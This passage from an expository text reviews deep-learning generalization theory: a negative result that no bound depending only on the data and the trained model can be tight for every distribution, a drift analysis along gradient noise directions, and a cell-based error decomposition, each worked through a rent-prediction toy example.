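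### Limits on bounds that are tight for every distribution

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove a further negative result in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. In the overparameterised setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained model can be tight, meaning close to the true population risk, for all learning algorithms and all distributions. This result does not depend on uniform convergence. For bounds that may also depend on the algorithm, they prove that if an algorithm predicts well on certain distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

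The city with a million districts shows why. Suppose the training flats all rent for 0.6, and gradient flow from zero predicts a rent of zero in every unseen district. If flats in the unseen districts also rent for 0.6, the population risk is almost 0.18. If they rent for 0.2, the risk is about 0.02. The training set, the trained model and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only these three must give the same bound. If that bound is valid in the first case, it is too large by at least about 0.16 in the second.

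A bound can still be tight for the distributions that occur in practice, but only if its proof assumes something about them. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume limits on c and θ that hold for nearly all training sets. Recording c and θ in a training run cannot replace this assumption, because the run would look the same in both cities.

### Slow drift along noise directions

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, follow the model's outputs on training and test examples instead of using a ball in parameter space, and they allow the tangent kernel to change during training. They divide the directions of possible training-set error into a signal channel, along which training can remove loss, and a reservoir, along which it removes none. They prove that error in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction.

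This exact statement is of little use for very wide networks. Their tangent kernel usually has only positive eigenvalues, so training removes some loss in every direction and the reservoir contains only zero. Litman and Guo also prove a graded version for directions along which training removes at most a small amount s of loss per unit of squared error. These directions affect test predictions by at most order √s.

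The sample size affects the bounds through the noise in the signal channel. A direction is a noise direction if the gradient along it averages to zero over fresh examples. If the parameters did not depend on the training examples, the average gradient over n of them would have a mean square of order 1/n along this direction. Because the parameters do depend on them, Litman and Guo assume that replacing two training examples changes the gradient on either of them, along the noise direction, by only order 1/n. The mean square is then still of order 1/n, so the typical speed along the direction is of order 1/√n.

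For training time T, step size η and batch size b, they obtain

movement of test predictions due to noise = order of T/√n + √(ηT/b).

The first term is steady drift. The second is a random walk caused by the choice of batches, and it disappears in gradient flow. Along a direction with signal, the gradient does not shrink with n, so the movement is of order T. Leaving out constants, with n = 10,000, T = 10, η = 0.01 and b = 100, noise moves the predictions by about 0.13 and signal moves them by 10.

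For a fixed training time T, the drift along noise directions falls as 1/√n, and its contribution to the squared error falls as 1/n. If T grows as √n, the drift no longer shrinks. The theorem does not bound the population risk, because it does not limit the error from signal the model has not yet learned.

The rate depends on how much the gradient is assumed to change when two examples are replaced. If that change were of order 1/√n instead of 1/n, the same proof would give a drift of only order T/n^(1/4). For non-convex losses, the general stability limits guarantee a change of order 1/n only while T stays bounded, so Litman and Guo assume a form of stability that those limits don't guarantee for long training.

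The theorem does not settle the linear example either, although its assumption holds there because the gradient does not depend on w. For n = 1,000, the average gradient has length 0.06 in the signal part and 0.18 in the noise part, and both shrink like 1/√n. The noise is harmless because, in a million dimensions, a fresh example's noise part is nearly perpendicular to that of the average gradient. The estimate T/√n does not take this into account.

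Litman and Guo also derive a training rule that updates a parameter only if its average gradient is large enough compared with how much the gradient varies between examples. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 95 per cent accuracy on held-out data after 5,950 steps with this rule and 29,450 with AdamW, a standard optimiser. The result supports the idea that suppressing noisy gradients helps, but the experiment does not test how the error depends on n.

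### Cells around the training inputs

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, divide the input space into n cells, each containing one training input. One option is to assign every possible input to the nearest training input. For squared loss and gradient descent with weight decay, they bound the population error by three times the sum of three average squared differences:

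- The prediction variation error compares the network's output at a fresh input with its output at the training input in the same cell.
- The optimisation error compares the network's output at that training input with the training label.
- The data error compares the training label with the true function at the fresh input.

The data error does not depend on the network. If the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance σ² and all cells are equally likely, the noise contributes, with probability at least 1 − δ and for a single output,

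6σ²(1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Only the fluctuation shrinks as 1/√n. The leading part, 6σ², is six times the variance of the noise and remains however large the sample is. With σ = 0.5, it is 1.5. The comparison uses a single noisy label for each cell, so it does not account for averaging over neighbouring examples, which is how regression normally reduces the effect of noise.

Without label noise, the data error depends on how much the true function varies within a cell. Wang and colleagues do not assume that the function is smooth, so they obtain no rate. If the function's slope is bounded and the inputs fill a k-dimensional cube evenly, the cell width scales as n^(−1/k) and the data error as n^(−2/k). The error then shrinks as 1/√n when k = 4. When k = 10, it shrinks as n^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as much data.

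Each step multiplies the prediction variation error by 1 − 2ηλ, where λ is the weight decay strength, until only a remainder is left. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, halving the error takes about 35,000 steps. Wang and colleagues use this slow decay to explain grokking, in which a network starts to predict well long after it has fitted the training data. The remainder is small if the training gradient and the penalised loss are small and each layer responds to rescaling almost like a power function. None of these conditions automatically improves as n grows. Even if the remainder vanished, the network would be constant on each cell, so the bound can at best show that the network does as well as copying the label of the training input in the cell.

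The optimisation error is at most six times the training loss if the cells are equally likely, and this bound is larger if they are not. To show that the training loss becomes small, Wang and colleagues assume that the set of perfect fits separates the initial weights from a small ball around zero. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so under this assumption they would have to pass close to a perfect fit.

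This assumption cannot hold when there is more than one training example and the labels are noisy. Fitting n labels imposes n equations on the weights, so with probability 1 the set of perfect fits is either empty or has n fewer dimensions than the weight space. A set can separate a region into two parts only if it has at most one dimension fewer than the region. In the rent problem, the two training flats leave a line of perfect fits in three-dimensional space, and a path can go round a line. The data-error bound and the division into three errors do not need this assumption, but the guarantee for the optimisation error does. That guarantee is of order η² for equally likely cells, so smaller steps improve it but more data does not.
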